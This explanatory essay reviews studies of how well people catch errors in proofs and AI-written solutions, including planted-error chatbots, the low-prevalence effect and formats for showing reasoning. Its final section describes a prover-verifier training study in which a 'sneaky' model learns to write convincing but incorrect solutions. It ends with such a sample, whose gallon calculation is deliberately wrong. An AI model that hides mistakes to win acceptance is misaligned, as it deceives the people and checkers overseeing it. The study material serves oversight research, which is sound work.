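The claim is true, but the argument uses only the fact that p is odd. If the argument worked, it would also work for 9, but 9² − 1 is 80, which is not a multiple of 24. The missing fact is that p is not a multiple of 3, so either p − 1 or p + 1 is. A reader can use simple arithmetic to discover that something is missing, even without knowing how to repair the argument.

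An unused assumption doesn't always mean that an argument is flawed. For example, someone might prove that n² + n is even for every odd n by writing it as n(n + 1) and noting that one of two consecutive numbers is always even. This proof never uses the assumption that n is odd, because the result also holds for even n. A reader who rejected every argument with an unused assumption would reject some valid ones, so it is better to look for a counterexample first.

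### Practice at judging and diagnosing

If students rarely have to judge proofs, practice might help them find errors. In 2010 Powers, Craviotto and Grassl published a study of whether validating proofs improves students' proof writing in abstract algebra. An improvement in proof writing would not necessarily mean that students had become better at rejecting flawed proofs.

A small comparison of university courses addresses the question more directly. *Validation of Mathematical Proofs* (Assessment & Evaluation Center for Inquiry-Based Learning in Mathematics, 2009) reports interviews with 24 number theory students. Fourteen had taken an inquiry-based course, in which students typically work on problems and discuss one another's solutions instead of mainly listening to lectures. The interviewers asked all 24 students to rate how convincing they found ten arguments, on a scale from 1 to 5.

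| Course | Valid arguments | Invalid arguments | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiry-based | 4.3 | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| Other | 4.0 | 3.4 | 0.6 |

The inquiry-based students were more convinced by the valid arguments and less convinced by the invalid ones, which suggests they were better at distinguishing the two, not just more suspicious. But the students were volunteers who were good at mathematics, they were not randomly assigned to courses, and the differences were not consistent across similar problems. Both groups also felt they understood the invalid arguments very well.

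Physics teachers have tried having students diagnose mistakes in their own work. In *Learning from mistakes*, Mason, Yerushalmi and colleagues argue that this should help because experts spend more time than novices monitoring their work and reconsidering their approach. Yerushalmi, Cohen and colleagues tested the idea in an introductory course of about 200 college students. Some tutorial groups served as a control, and the rest diagnosed their quiz solutions with one of three amounts of guidance.

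The guidance changed how well students diagnosed their mistakes, but their diagnosis scores did not correlate with how well they solved later problems. The quiz was unusual, which may have affected this result. Students who get help finding one set of mistakes also may not develop a habit of looking for mistakes on their own. And students who know a solution is wrong don't have to decide whether it is, which is the main difficulty for a novice with an unfamiliar solution.

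### Solving the problem first

A reader can also solve the problem before looking at the solution, then compare answers. This gives the reader an answer that doesn't depend on the author's reasoning. But people can become attached to their own mistakes, as many did with the Linda problem.

Whether comparing a solution's answer with their own helps readers depends on how often they can solve such problems. Suppose that every flawed solution has a wrong answer and that the reader rejects any solution whose answer differs from their own. Suppose also that when the reader and the author are both wrong, they get the same answer half the time.

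| Problems the reader can solve | Hit rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 10% |
| 60% | 80% | 40% |
| 20% | 60% | 80% |

Strong solvers can check a solution very well by comparing its answer with their own. A reader who can solve only a fifth of the problems rejects sound solutions more often than flawed ones this way, and would do better by guessing. If s is the share of problems that the reader can solve, the hit rate is (1 + s)/2 and the false alarm rate is 1 − s, so comparing answers beats guessing only when s is more than a third. The threshold is higher if readers and authors tend to make the same mistake, as most people do on the bat-and-ball problem.

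Weak solvers whose answer differs from the solution's can still take the difference as a reason to check again, though not as proof that the solution is wrong. Comparing answers also won't expose a bad method that reaches the right answer.

### What training did for peer reviewers

Journal peer reviewers know far more about their subject than novices do, yet they miss most planted errors. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, analysed a trial with 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a general medical journal. One group attended face-to-face training, another received a self-taught package, and a third had no training. Every reviewer received the same three papers during the trial, each with nine major and five minor planted errors of method.

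Before any training, reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors (29%) in the first paper. The averages for the second and third papers were 2.71 and 3.0. The papers differed, so training may not explain even this small rise. Schroter and colleagues conclude that short training packages have only a slight effect.

*Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004) first reported the trial. According to a summary from ASAPbio, an organisation that promotes open scientific publishing, both trained groups found significantly more major errors than the control group after training, but the advantage was gone six months later. *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding* attributes the improvement to the self-taught package alone.

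Trained reviewers were also more likely to recommend rejection. All three papers contained major errors, so rejecting them was reasonable, but the trial could not show whether training would also make reviewers reject more sound papers. Reviewers had to name specific errors, which they could not do just by being more suspicious. However, a reviewer who lists more objections will probably identify more of the planted errors, even without getting better at telling real faults from imaginary ones.

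Reviewers most often detected a biased way of assigning patients to treatments. More than 60% of those who rejected a paper identified this error, compared with fewer than 40% of those who didn't. Many reviewers therefore let a paper through without mentioning a basic flaw in its design.

Later trials have had mostly similar results. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, found ten studies of training for reviewers and concluded that training may slightly improve their ability to detect errors. Emails that reminded reviewers to use a reporting checklist probably made little or no difference to how completely papers reported their methods and results. These findings suggest that a short lesson may not make novices good at finding errors, although reviewing a medical paper is a much broader task than checking a proof of a few lines.

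### Chatbots that sound less sure

AI systems tend to give long, confident answers even when they are wrong. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, tested two changes to a chatbot for students of science and technical subjects. One version gave shorter answers, and another always expressed uncertainty.

Learners who used a less wordy chatbot were better at detecting logical fallacies, such as concluding that one thing causes another because the two occur together. Perhaps a faulty inference is easier to see with less text around it. The shorter answers did not lead learners to consult other resources more.

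The chatbot that always sounded unsure made learners less likely to adopt its wrong answers, but had mixed effects on how much they learned. Its warnings were the same whether the answer was right or wrong, so learners couldn't use them to decide which answers to doubt. The drop in adopted errors therefore seems to reflect greater suspicion more than greater skill. Li and colleagues suggest that such signals need to be more credible, and that learners need support to stay engaged when they stop relying on the chatbot. Because the comparison was quasi-experimental, it is also harder to be sure that the changes to the chatbot caused the differences.

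### Marking an AI's work in class

Some teachers now use AI mistakes in lessons. *Enhancing students’ authentic mathematical problem-solving skills and confidence through error analysis* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared two fifth-grade classes in Taiwan over ten weeks. In one class, 28 pupils worked in small groups to find and explain errors in solutions by GPT-4, which had answered only 40% of a trial set of problems correctly. The other class, with 31 pupils, had ordinary lessons with the same teacher and materials.

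The pupils who analysed errors became better than the other class at solving realistic word problems, and the low achievers among them improved too. So analysing errors can help pupils who know relatively little, at least with support from classmates and a teacher. But the tests measured problem solving and confidence, not how well pupils found errors. Both high and low achievers became more confident in mathematics, which is welcome in a classroom but could make poor checkers worse if their accuracy doesn't also improve.

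*Development of an MEB Novice Chatbot to Improve Chemical Engineering Critical Thinking* (Chen and Ratanalert, 2025) describes a chatbot built at Columbia University that makes typical student mistakes and defends them confidently. Chen and Ratanalert wanted it to be right about 70% of the time, but the lowest rate they had reached was about 80%. A mixture of right and wrong answers is useful for practice, because students can't succeed by objecting to everything.

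*Evaluating Student Concept Mastery through Critical Analysis of AI-Generated Engineering Mechanics Solutions* (Rape, 2026) describes a mechanics course in Pennsylvania that included AI solutions in its exams. The 24 students took two midterms, each with two ordinary problems and two AI solutions to critique. They did not know how accurate each solution was, and had to identify any errors, explain the correct reasoning and give the right approach. Each exam had two versions, so that half the class solved a problem on a given topic while the other half critiqued a solution on the same topic.

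Students averaged 21.15 out of 25 on the critiques and 19.1 on the ordinary problems. Rape suggests that critiques help weaker students earn some marks, because someone who can't start a problem can still comment on a solution. That makes the higher scores poor evidence of skill at finding errors. The critique marks also combined finding errors with explaining and correcting them, and students weren't tested before and after the course to see whether their checking improved.

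Students scored higher on the critiques than on the ordinary problems in seven of the eight topics, though Rape describes the critique scores as "universally higher". The exception was stress concentration, where the AI solution had fundamental flaws and students averaged 18 on the critique and 21.25 on the ordinary problem. With about 12 students in each group, this difference could be chance, but Rape also raises the possibility that students were relying on the AI being mostly right.

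The exam depends on someone knowing what the errors are, and the AI did not list its own errors reliably. For one problem, about two rods that support a beam, Rape asked the model to include several errors and list them separately. The first error listed was an equation with the wrong signs, but the "correct" equation is the same one with every sign reversed, so the two are equivalent. Another listed error was using d² instead of πd²/4 as the area of a round rod. According to the list, this makes the stress about 1.27 times too large. It actually makes the stress too small, because the same force acts on a larger area. A teacher who marked from this list without checking it could penalize a student who was right.

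## How well do people catch mistakes in AI-written solutions?

Estimates of how often people miss an AI's mistakes range from about 8% to 85%. Both figures come from recent studies in which students read AI answers on introductory material, so the difficulty of the subject does not explain the gap.

### Learning from a chatbot with planted errors

The high figure comes from Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* They built a chatbot to help people learn introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors. The 177 participants, a mix of college students and adult learners, worked through practice problems and consulted the chatbot whenever they liked. They also had an online textbook and could search the web. Each chatbot response had a button for reporting problems, and the researchers offered a small bonus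 to encourage reports.

According to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), participants had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error. Those who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, while a group whose chatbot made no errors got 60% to 66% right on the same problems. Some people may have noticed an error without reporting it, but if many had, the scores would presumably not have been so low. The study was quasi-experimental, so the groups may also have differed in other ways.

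Some participants checked an answer only when it seemed to conflict with what they already knew. This works well for experts, but beginners have little knowledge to check an answer against. For example, someone new to statistics will probably see nothing wrong with the claim that a 95% confidence interval contains 95% of the data. The interval is actually a range of plausible values for an unknown quantity, such as an average, and most of the data can lie outside it. Other participants assumed that the chatbot knew better than they did. In their later paper, Li and colleagues also mention cognitive overload and a preference for short-term gains.

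People who trusted the chatbot less reported its errors more often. They may have been better at spotting errors, or they may just have been more willing to report any answer, right or wrong.

### Engineering students who caught most errors

Deutsch and Oca (2026), in *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, found almost the opposite. They showed 38 engineering students four multiple-choice questions, two on mechanics and two on electricity and magnetism. Every student had taken or was taking at least one of the two subjects. Each question came with an answer and a short rationale from OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and the students judged whether the solution was correct.

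| Solution | Sound or flawed | Right verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanics 1 | Flawed | 36 of 38 |
| Electricity and magnetism 1 | Flawed | 34 of 38 |
| Mechanics 2 | Sound | 34 of 38 |
| Electricity and magnetism 2 | Sound | 26 of 38 |

The students accepted flawed solutions 7.9% of the time and rejected sound ones 21.1% of the time. If these rates came from a single reader, they would give a d′ of about 2.2 and show a bias towards rejecting solutions.

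Yet Deutsch and Oca conclude that engineering students do not reliably detect an AI's wrong solutions. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that students caught 92% of them. The conclusion is defensible in a weak sense, because some students accepted a flawed solution with high confidence, and one false acceptance in 13 may be too many when a mistake could do serious harm. But the students had more trouble judging correct solutions, and nearly a third of them rejected the second correct one on electricity and magnetism.

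Students who used AI more often tended to judge fewer of the four solutions correctly (a correlation of −0.36). Deutsch and Oca describe this as lower accuracy at detecting wrong solutions, but the score also counted verdicts on correct solutions, and 16 of the 22 wrong verdicts were rejections of correct work. The heavier AI users may therefore have done worse because they rejected more correct solutions, not because they missed more errors.

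The design probably made errors easier to detect than they are in ordinary use. Students could answer the multiple-choice question themselves and then compare their answer with the solution's, which works well for people who can usually solve such problems. The survey also had only two flawed solutions, so the 92% could be quite different for another pair.

### Two early studies of ChatGPT

In *Unreflected Acceptance* (Krupp, Steinert and colleagues, 2023), students who knew the subject still accepted many of ChatGPT's wrong answers. The 27 participants, mostly students of physics or related fields, had half an hour to solve four problems adapted from a physics olympiad with the help of ChatGPT 3.5. The researchers made sure that ChatGPT could not solve the problems directly. Students could rate each of its answers as good, neutral or bad, and two physicists later judged the same answers.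 The physicists considered about 22% correct. The students rated 91% of the correct answers as good, but also 57% of the wrong ones.

The 57% figure apparently excludes answers that students rated neutral. Students rated 47% of all answers as good, which would be impossible if they had rated 57% of the wrong answers and 91% of the right ones as good. Without the neutral ratings, the overall share is 66%, which is consistent with those two figures. Some neutral ratings may reflect doubts about wrong answers, so 57% probably overstates how often students believed a wrong answer.

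These students averaged one point out of 12 on the problems, and 12 of them scored zero. They had studied physics for years, but the problems were too hard for them, so many were in a novice's position.

In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2024) asked 12 people with programming experience to assess ChatGPT's answers to questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help one another. Five of the eight ChatGPT answers were wrong. Participants also saw a human answer to each question. They knew that their task was to verify the answers, had 20 minutes, and could run the code or search the web, but they still missed 39% of the wrong ChatGPT answers.

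Seven of the 12 participants said the explanations seemed logical and insightful, and six blamed their own lack of expertise. However, people who were more familiar with a topic were not significantly better at catching wrong answers on it, though with so few participants the study could have detected only a large difference.

Both studies used early versions of ChatGPT, which much better models have since replaced. The studies are still useful evidence about readers, although newer models may make mistakes that are harder to spot.

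### Code that passes its tests

AI agents now write and edit whole programs, and the user may see little besides the result. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people who knew basic Python completed six tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, and in two it failed an automatic check, which included a comment on the problem. In the other two the code had a silent defect, meaning it passed the check but broke a stated requirement or failed in an unusual case. Participants knew that the check covered only basic functions.

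The programmers found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). The rate rose with experience, from 17% for beginners to 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced ones, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. The rate varied even more by task, from 8% to 75%, so a study using only one of these tasks could have found a very different overall rate.

When participants missed a defect, they rated their confidence in the code 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. Their average confidence was hardly higher when they had fixed the defect. They spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, but this doesn't prove that checking more slowly helps people find defects, because repairing a defect also takes time.

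### Why the results differ

The table compares these studies with *Human-AI Interaction* (2026), in which students compared several AI models' answers to questions about digital logic circuits. On seven of the questions, no model's answer matched the official solution, but students labelled a wrong answer correct in 68% of their judgments.

| Study | Had readers studied the topic? | What were they asked to do? | How much was wrong? | Errors missed |
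|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | They were learning it | Solve problems, report errors | Planted errors | About 85% |
| *Human-AI Interaction* | Not stated | Say which model was right | All answers to seven questions | 68% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Yes, at varying levels | Deliver working code | Two of six silently, two visibly | 61% |
| Krupp and colleagues | Yes, but the problems were very hard | Solve problems, rate answers | About 78% | 57% |
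| Kabir and colleagues | Familiarity varied | Judge answers | Five of eight | 39% |
| Deutsch and Oca | Yes | Judge solutions | Two of four | 8% |

The two lowest miss rates come from the studies where judging was the whole task. In the studies of statistics, physics and coding, people came across the errors while working on something else. A learner who stops to check the chatbot has less time for the practice problems, and a programmer whose code has passed a test has a reason to move on. The question about logic circuits may have misled students in a different way, because students who are asked which model is right may assume that one of them must be right.

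Knowledge probably explains much of the remaining difference, but its effect depends on the problem. The engineering students judging basic mechanics and the physics students struggling with olympiad problems had all studied their subject, but probably only the engineering students could have got most of the answers right themselves.

In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues found that prior knowledge also helped learners of mathematics. They gave 252 people either no feedback or AI feedback with errors in none, half or all of the cases. People who received more errors considered the feedback less accurate, and those who knew more at the start were better at recognising bad feedback. But readers can know that a source is unreliable without knowing which of its answers to reject.

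The studies disagree about whether experience with AI helps people catch its mistakes. Among the engineering students, heavier users made more wrong judgments. But in the statistics chatbot study, people with less chatbot experience reported fewer of the errors. Among the programmers, experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Perhaps experience teaches some people where an AI tends to fail and others that it usually succeeds. The studies also measured different things, so they may conflict less than they seem to.

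### Saying you check, and being cautious

Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the US for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. They found high awareness of AI mistakes, and many respondents said they check AI output, for instance against other online sources. These reports could well be true even if respondents are poor at detecting mistakes. The programmers who missed silent defects also did some checking, but it was often too general to expose the defect.

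People may also be looking for problems other than mistakes. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) examined 172 occasions on which novice software students said they had questioned or redirected an AI. Only 29 involved something incorrect. In 128, the output didn't suit the student's project, which may be easier for novices to see because they know what they wanted. The figures leave out mistakes the students never noticed, so they can't be used to calculate a detection rate.

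Caution about a solution can be mistaken for skill at finding errors. In *Students' Validation Criteria for AI-Generated Physics Solutions*, Suárez and González (2026) had 20 trainee physics teachers try a problem about electric fields and then read an AI's solution to it. All the AI solutions were correct. After one reading, none of the trainees accepted the solution outright, 16 leaned towards accepting it but wanted to check something, and four did not accept it.

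Twelve of the 20 trainees had failed to solve the problem, and they hesitated mainly because they couldn't follow the integration. They would probably have hesitated over a flawed solution too, without finding the flaw. The trainees had spent the first part of the class writing down how to judge a solution, so they were probably warier than someone using AI at home.

People can also criticise a solution for the wrong reasons. In *Probing AI-generated physics solutions and preparing students to critique them* (Borse, Bralin and colleagues, 2026), 24 groups of students assessed an AI solution that had skipped the numerical work needed for a full answer. Among the 15 groups that had prepared by solving a related problem, many accepted the solution largely because it looked polished, and several others criticised it because of their own misconceptions about physics.

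### When mistakes become rare

In most of these experiments, at least a third of the AI's answers were wrong. A good AI model makes far fewer mistakes on ordinary questions, and research on visual search suggests that each mistake could be easier to miss when mistakes are rare.

In a visual search experiment, people look for a target in a series of images, such as a weapon in luggage X-rays. In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this increase the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in trained radiologists and airport security staff, so expertise doesn't remove it.

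*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before they reported one (a shift in criterion), but their ability to tell targets from other things (d′) did not reliably change. The average criterion shift was large, though smaller studies tended to report bigger shifts, which may reflect publication bias.

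Such a shift could greatly change the results of a study like Deutsch and Oca's. Suppose the engineering students spent months using an AI that was nearly always right and came to reject only 2% of its sound solutions instead of 21%. With the same d′ of 2.2, they would catch about 56% of the flawed ones instead of 92%.

Whether this would happen depends partly on feedback. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after each image whether they had been right. Without feedback, the effect sometimes disappears, and in some sorting tasks it reverses, so that people apply the rare label more readily. Programmers often find out whether an AI's code works, but a historian who asks about calculus may never learn whether the answer was right. The historian could still come to expect few errors because of the AI's reputation.

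In the coding experiment, wariness may have faded quickly. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects when the task just before had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the defect. The second group had only six people, so this result needs repeating. Participants also improved from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after seeing how their first three solutions had done, while their confidence stayed about the same.

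People may also miss rare targets for reasons largely unrelated to how much evidence they require. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that many misses were hasty responses that people corrected when given the chance. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute the misses to lapses of attention. Hasty key presses seem unlikely to matter much when someone spends several minutes on a solution, but wandering attention could easily lead them to miss an error.

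Asking more people does not necessarily help. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people who labelled data for AI systems missed more targets when targets were rare. Combining several people's answers usually reduced errors. But when only 10% of items were targets, individuals in one experiment missed more than half of them, and combining their answers raised the miss rate further. If most readers trust an AI too much, a majority vote among them will also accept too many of its mistakes.

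Rarer mistakes are still better overall, even if readers miss a larger share of them. Suppose that readers of AI solutions missed errors at the rates in the 2005 experiment. Out of 10,000 solutions, they would accept 350 flawed ones if half were wrong (5,000 × 7%), and 30 if 1% were wrong (100 × 30%). Even if they caught no errors in the second case, they would accept only 100 flawed solutions. But a person whose job is to catch those 100 errors would miss 30% of them, compared with 7% when half the solutions were wrong.

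## Does the way an AI sets out its steps change what people catch?

An AI system can give the same answer with no reasons, with a page of working or with a diagram. Developers can change the format far more easily than teach millions of users to check proofs, so even a modest increase in the errors people catch would be useful. Three experiments from 2026 compared formats, but in all three the researchers conclude more than their data support.

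### Hard exam problems, with and without reasons

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) studied how explanations affect people who can't check the answer themselves. They gave 125 high school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very competitive Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. Half the answers were wrong.

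The researchers randomly divided the participants into five groups of 25. One group saw only the answers. Another also saw the reasoning trace, the text the model produces before its final answer, and a third saw a summary of the trace. The other two groups saw arguments that a second model wrote afterwards. One saw arguments for the answer, and the other saw arguments both for and against it. The d′ values below were calculated as if each group were a single reader.

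| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60% | 54% | 0.16 |
| Reasoning trace | 75% | 54% | 0.57 |
| Summary of the trace | 66% | 51% | 0.39 |
| Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 0.54 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative", because they make people accept more answers, right or wrong. For traces, the figures don't support this. If traces persuaded people without informing them, people would accept more right answers and more wrong ones. But people who saw the trace accepted many more right answers than people who saw only the answer, and about the same share of wrong ones (53% and 55%, calculated from the paper's precision and recall figures).

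The researchers also write that traces significantly increased "false trust", which they define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. Yet in their results this share was lower with the trace (42%) than with the answer alone (47%).

Comparing traces with arguments for and against an answer gives their worry more support. Both groups gave the right verdict 60.4% of the time, compared with 53.8% for people who saw only the answer, but the people who saw traces accepted more of the wrong answers. d′ was about the same in both groups, so the people who saw traces seem to have been more willing to accept answers in general, not worse at telling right from wrong. Someone who would lose a lot by relying on a wrong answer might reasonably prefer to see both sides. But the difference in wrong answers accepted was seven percentage points, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14).

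Most of the other differences are also uncertain, because each group judged only about 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones. The 95% confidence interval for the gain in accuracy from seeing both sides runs from −2.6 to +17 points. A second analysis by Palod and colleagues gives p = 0.03 for this gain, and p = 0.02 for the finding that people accepted more wrong answers after one-sided arguments than after two-sided ones. But the margins of error in that analysis are smaller than so few judgments could produce, even if every judgment were independent. A simple test of the same counts gives p of about 0.12 for the difference in wrong answers accepted.

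The clarity of a trace may have helped readers who couldn't solve the problem themselves. For each answer, readers said whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached it. They accepted 87% of answers when they said it had and 36% when they said it hadn't. The published rates imply that the model was right about 55% of the time when readers found the trace helpful and 44% when they didn't. Clarity was therefore a weak sign that an answer was right, and readers seem to have relied on it much too heavily. But they rated the trace after giving their verdict, so some may have called it helpful because they had already accepted the answer.

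This experiment comes closest to testing novices on the problems that people said they couldn't solve. On these, people gave the right verdict 47% of the time with the answer alone, 57% with arguments for and against, and 59% with the trace. When people said they knew the answer immediately, they were right 80% of the time with the answer alone and 64% with the trace, though probably on only a few dozen judgments.

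The arguments against an answer were also less useful than they might sound, because the second model had to argue against every answer, right or wrong. One problem was to find the integral of x² cos x/(1 + eˣ) from −π/2 to π/2, and the AI answered correctly. The case against its answer listed mistakes that somebody could make, such as getting a sign wrong or forgetting to halve the result, but the solution contained none of them. A reader who can't integrate has no good way to tell whether such objections are real.

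### Graphs, code and coloured text

Zhou and colleagues tested people who understood the material. Their 125 undergraduates checked solutions to school word problems, each four to seven steps long. One of the problems asks for the floor area of a bathroom, in square feet, that is 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 long. A flawed solution might run:

1. The width is 10 × 6 = 60 inches.
2. The length is 20 × 6 = 120 inches.
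3. The area is 60 × 120 = 7,200 square inches.
4. There are 12 inches in a foot, so the area is 7,200 ÷ 12 = 600 square feet.

A square foot contains 144 square inches, so the answer should be 50.

Each student saw ten solutions in one of four formats. The plain version was ordinary text. An interactive version split the text into steps that the reader could move through with buttons. A third version presented the steps as lines of simple code. The fourth was a graph, with a box for each quantity and arrows from the quantities used in a calculation to its result. In the bathroom problem, arrows would run from 10 and 6 to 60, and later from 7,200 and 12 to 600.

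| Format | Right verdicts | Faulty step identified | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

The share of correct verdicts is hard to interpret, because nine of the ten solutions each student saw were wrong. A student who rejected every solution without reading it would have scored 90%, higher than the average in any format. The interactive formats may have helped students find errors, or just made them more suspicious. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance and explain that an even mix would have needed 18 solutions per person, which they thought would tire students.

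Localisation, or picking out the wrong step, is better evidence than verdicts, because suspicion alone doesn't tell a reader which step is wrong. A blind guess among four to seven steps would be right 14% to 25% of the time. The share of right verdicts was 12 percentage points higher with the graph than with plain text. If that difference came entirely from students who rejected more solutions and guessed the step, localisation would have risen by roughly three points. It rose by 19, so the graph probably helped students find the errors.

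The paper gives the same result, H(3) = 13.12 and p = 0.004, for verdicts, localisation and time. Three different sets of measurements would almost never agree to two decimal places, so at least two of these results are probably copying errors. The one for time looks especially doubtful, because the averages differed by at most seven seconds, individual times varied by about 40 seconds, and no two formats differed significantly in pairwise tests. In the pairwise tests for verdicts and localisation, all three interactive formats did better than plain text, so the main finding doesn't depend on the repeated result.

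It is less clear that the graph itself caused the difference. All three interactive formats also put the problem beside the solution, summarised its key facts, and gave each quantity its own colour in both places. These additions could matter a lot, since readers often miss errors in the set-up of a solution when they don't go back to the problem. The three formats did not differ significantly from one another, as one might expect if these shared features caused most of the difference. To find out, researchers would have to add the features to plain text one at a time.

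No format supplies knowledge that the reader lacks. The graph makes it easy to see that the final area depends on 7,200 and 12, but a reader who thinks a square foot contains 12 square inches won't notice the error. The students in this experiment had all taken a mathematics course beyond high school and were checking problems meant for children. The results suggest that a good layout helps people use what they know, but they don't show that it helps novices.

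### The same problem in six formats

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, appear to have reached the opposite conclusion. They had GPT-5 solve problems in school mathematics, logic and factual research in six formats, then planted a single error in some of the solutions. Each of the fifty participants checked one problem for errors in all six formats.

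The formats differed in how the model organised its reasoning. In "plan first", it wrote a plan and then carried it out. In "smaller questions", it split the problem into parts and answered them in order. In "template", it applied a general method for that type of problem. "Several solutions" showed several attempts and the answer most of them reached. The table gives false alarms, where readers judged a sound solution to be flawed, and localisation, which is how often readers who picked out a step in a flawed solution chose the one with the error.

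| Format | Chosen as most helpful | False alarms | Faulty step identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 11 of 50 | 2 of 26 (7.7%) | 21 of 22 (95.5%) |
| Plan first | 13 of 50 | 5 of 26 (19.2%) | 12 of 21 (57.1%) |
| Smaller questions | 11 of 50 | 5 of 24 (20.8%) | 19 of 21 (90.5%) |
| Template | 7 of 50 | 4 of 23 (17.4%) | 12 of 23 (52.2%) |
| Several solutions | 0 of 50 | 13 of 104 (12.5%) | 30 of 41 (73.2%) |
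| Direct answer | 3 of 50 | 3 of 24 (12.5%) | 15 of 25 (60.0%) |

(The other five people saw no difference.)

Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer structured formats but check plain steps better. However, "plan first" beat plain steps by only two votes. The difference in false alarms is three verdicts, which could easily be chance (a simple test gives p = 0.42). The researchers also say that people trusted the "smaller questions" format for catching mistakes, but that it led them to see errors that weren't there. This too depends on a difference of three verdicts, and people located errors in that format nearly as well as in plain steps.

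The difference in localisation between plain steps and "plan first" is harder to dismiss. A simple test gives p = 0.004, although this is one of 15 possible comparisons among the six formats. The scoring may explain part of the difference. If a plan includes dividing by 12 and a later step carries out the division, a reader could reasonably mark either line, but only one contains the planted error. The plan may also have made the mistake harder to trace. Lim and colleagues used a different prompt for each format, so the solutions differed in length and wording as well as structure.

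People noticed that something was wrong in 92% to 96% of the flawed solutions, whatever the format. That is much higher than in most studies of AI-written solutions, perhaps because participants saw six versions of the same problem, some without errors, and could notice an error when two versions disagreed. People who ask an AI a question usually get only one solution, so they can't make this comparison.

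Readers who found the faulty step often couldn't identify the type of error. With plain steps, 10 of the 21 readers who located the error also chose the right type from a list, compared with none of the 12 who located it with "plan first". On a separate problem without planted errors, participants often disagreed about which step mattered most to the answer.

The two experiments' results conflict less than they seem to. Zhou and colleagues made the same reasoning easier to navigate, while Lim and colleagues changed the reasoning itself. Every format in Lim's experiment was also shown as a list of separate steps, so the plain steps may have been more like Zhou's interactive text than like the ordinary text that did worst. Short, separate steps could therefore help, while a plan or template could give the reader more to check.

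Participants in all three experiments also knew their job was to judge solutions. A clearer format might be less helpful to people who are busy working on their own problems, like the statistics learners in Li and colleagues' study.

### Training a model to write checkable solutions

Developers can also train a model to write steps that are easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this at OpenAI with school word problems. The models are now far out of date, but the experiment shows how training can affect the steps as well as the answers.

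The researchers first rewarded a model only for reaching the right final answer, regardless of whether anyone could follow its steps. The model became more accurate, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

They then trained the model against a much smaller one, the verifier, in repeated rounds:

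1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. The large model writes solutions in two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earns the most for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earns the most for incorrect solutions that convince the verifier.
3. The researchers add these solutions to the verifier's training examples, and the next round begins.

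The idea is that a verifier trained on many convincing but incorrect solutions learns to reject them, so the helpful model has to write solutions that even a weak checker can recognise as correct. Kirchner and colleagues hoped that people would also find these solutions easier to check, although no person took part in the training.

In a test with 75 people and nearly 16,000 judgments, people judged the helpful model's solutions faster and more accurately as its training went on. Half the solutions were correct and half were incorrect, so people could not have improved much by becoming more trusting or more suspicious. By the end, the solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's and more often correct. They were still correct less often than those of the model rewarded only for its answers, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax".

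The method needs problems with known answers, and it worked badly when the verifier was extremely small or as large as the model it was checking. The researchers tried it only on school mathematics, where most adults can follow every step given enough time. Making the steps of a research proof clear to someone who doesn't know the subject would be much harder.

The training also produced a model that was good at hiding mistakes. This solution, shortened from one of its later attempts, works out how two flatmates should split the cost of paint:

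1. The rooms need 600 + 300 + 250 = 1,150 square feet of paint.
2. A gallon covers 400 square feet, so they need 1,150 ÷ 400 = 3.25 gallons, which means buying 4.
3. Four gallons at $50 each cost $200, so each person pays $100.

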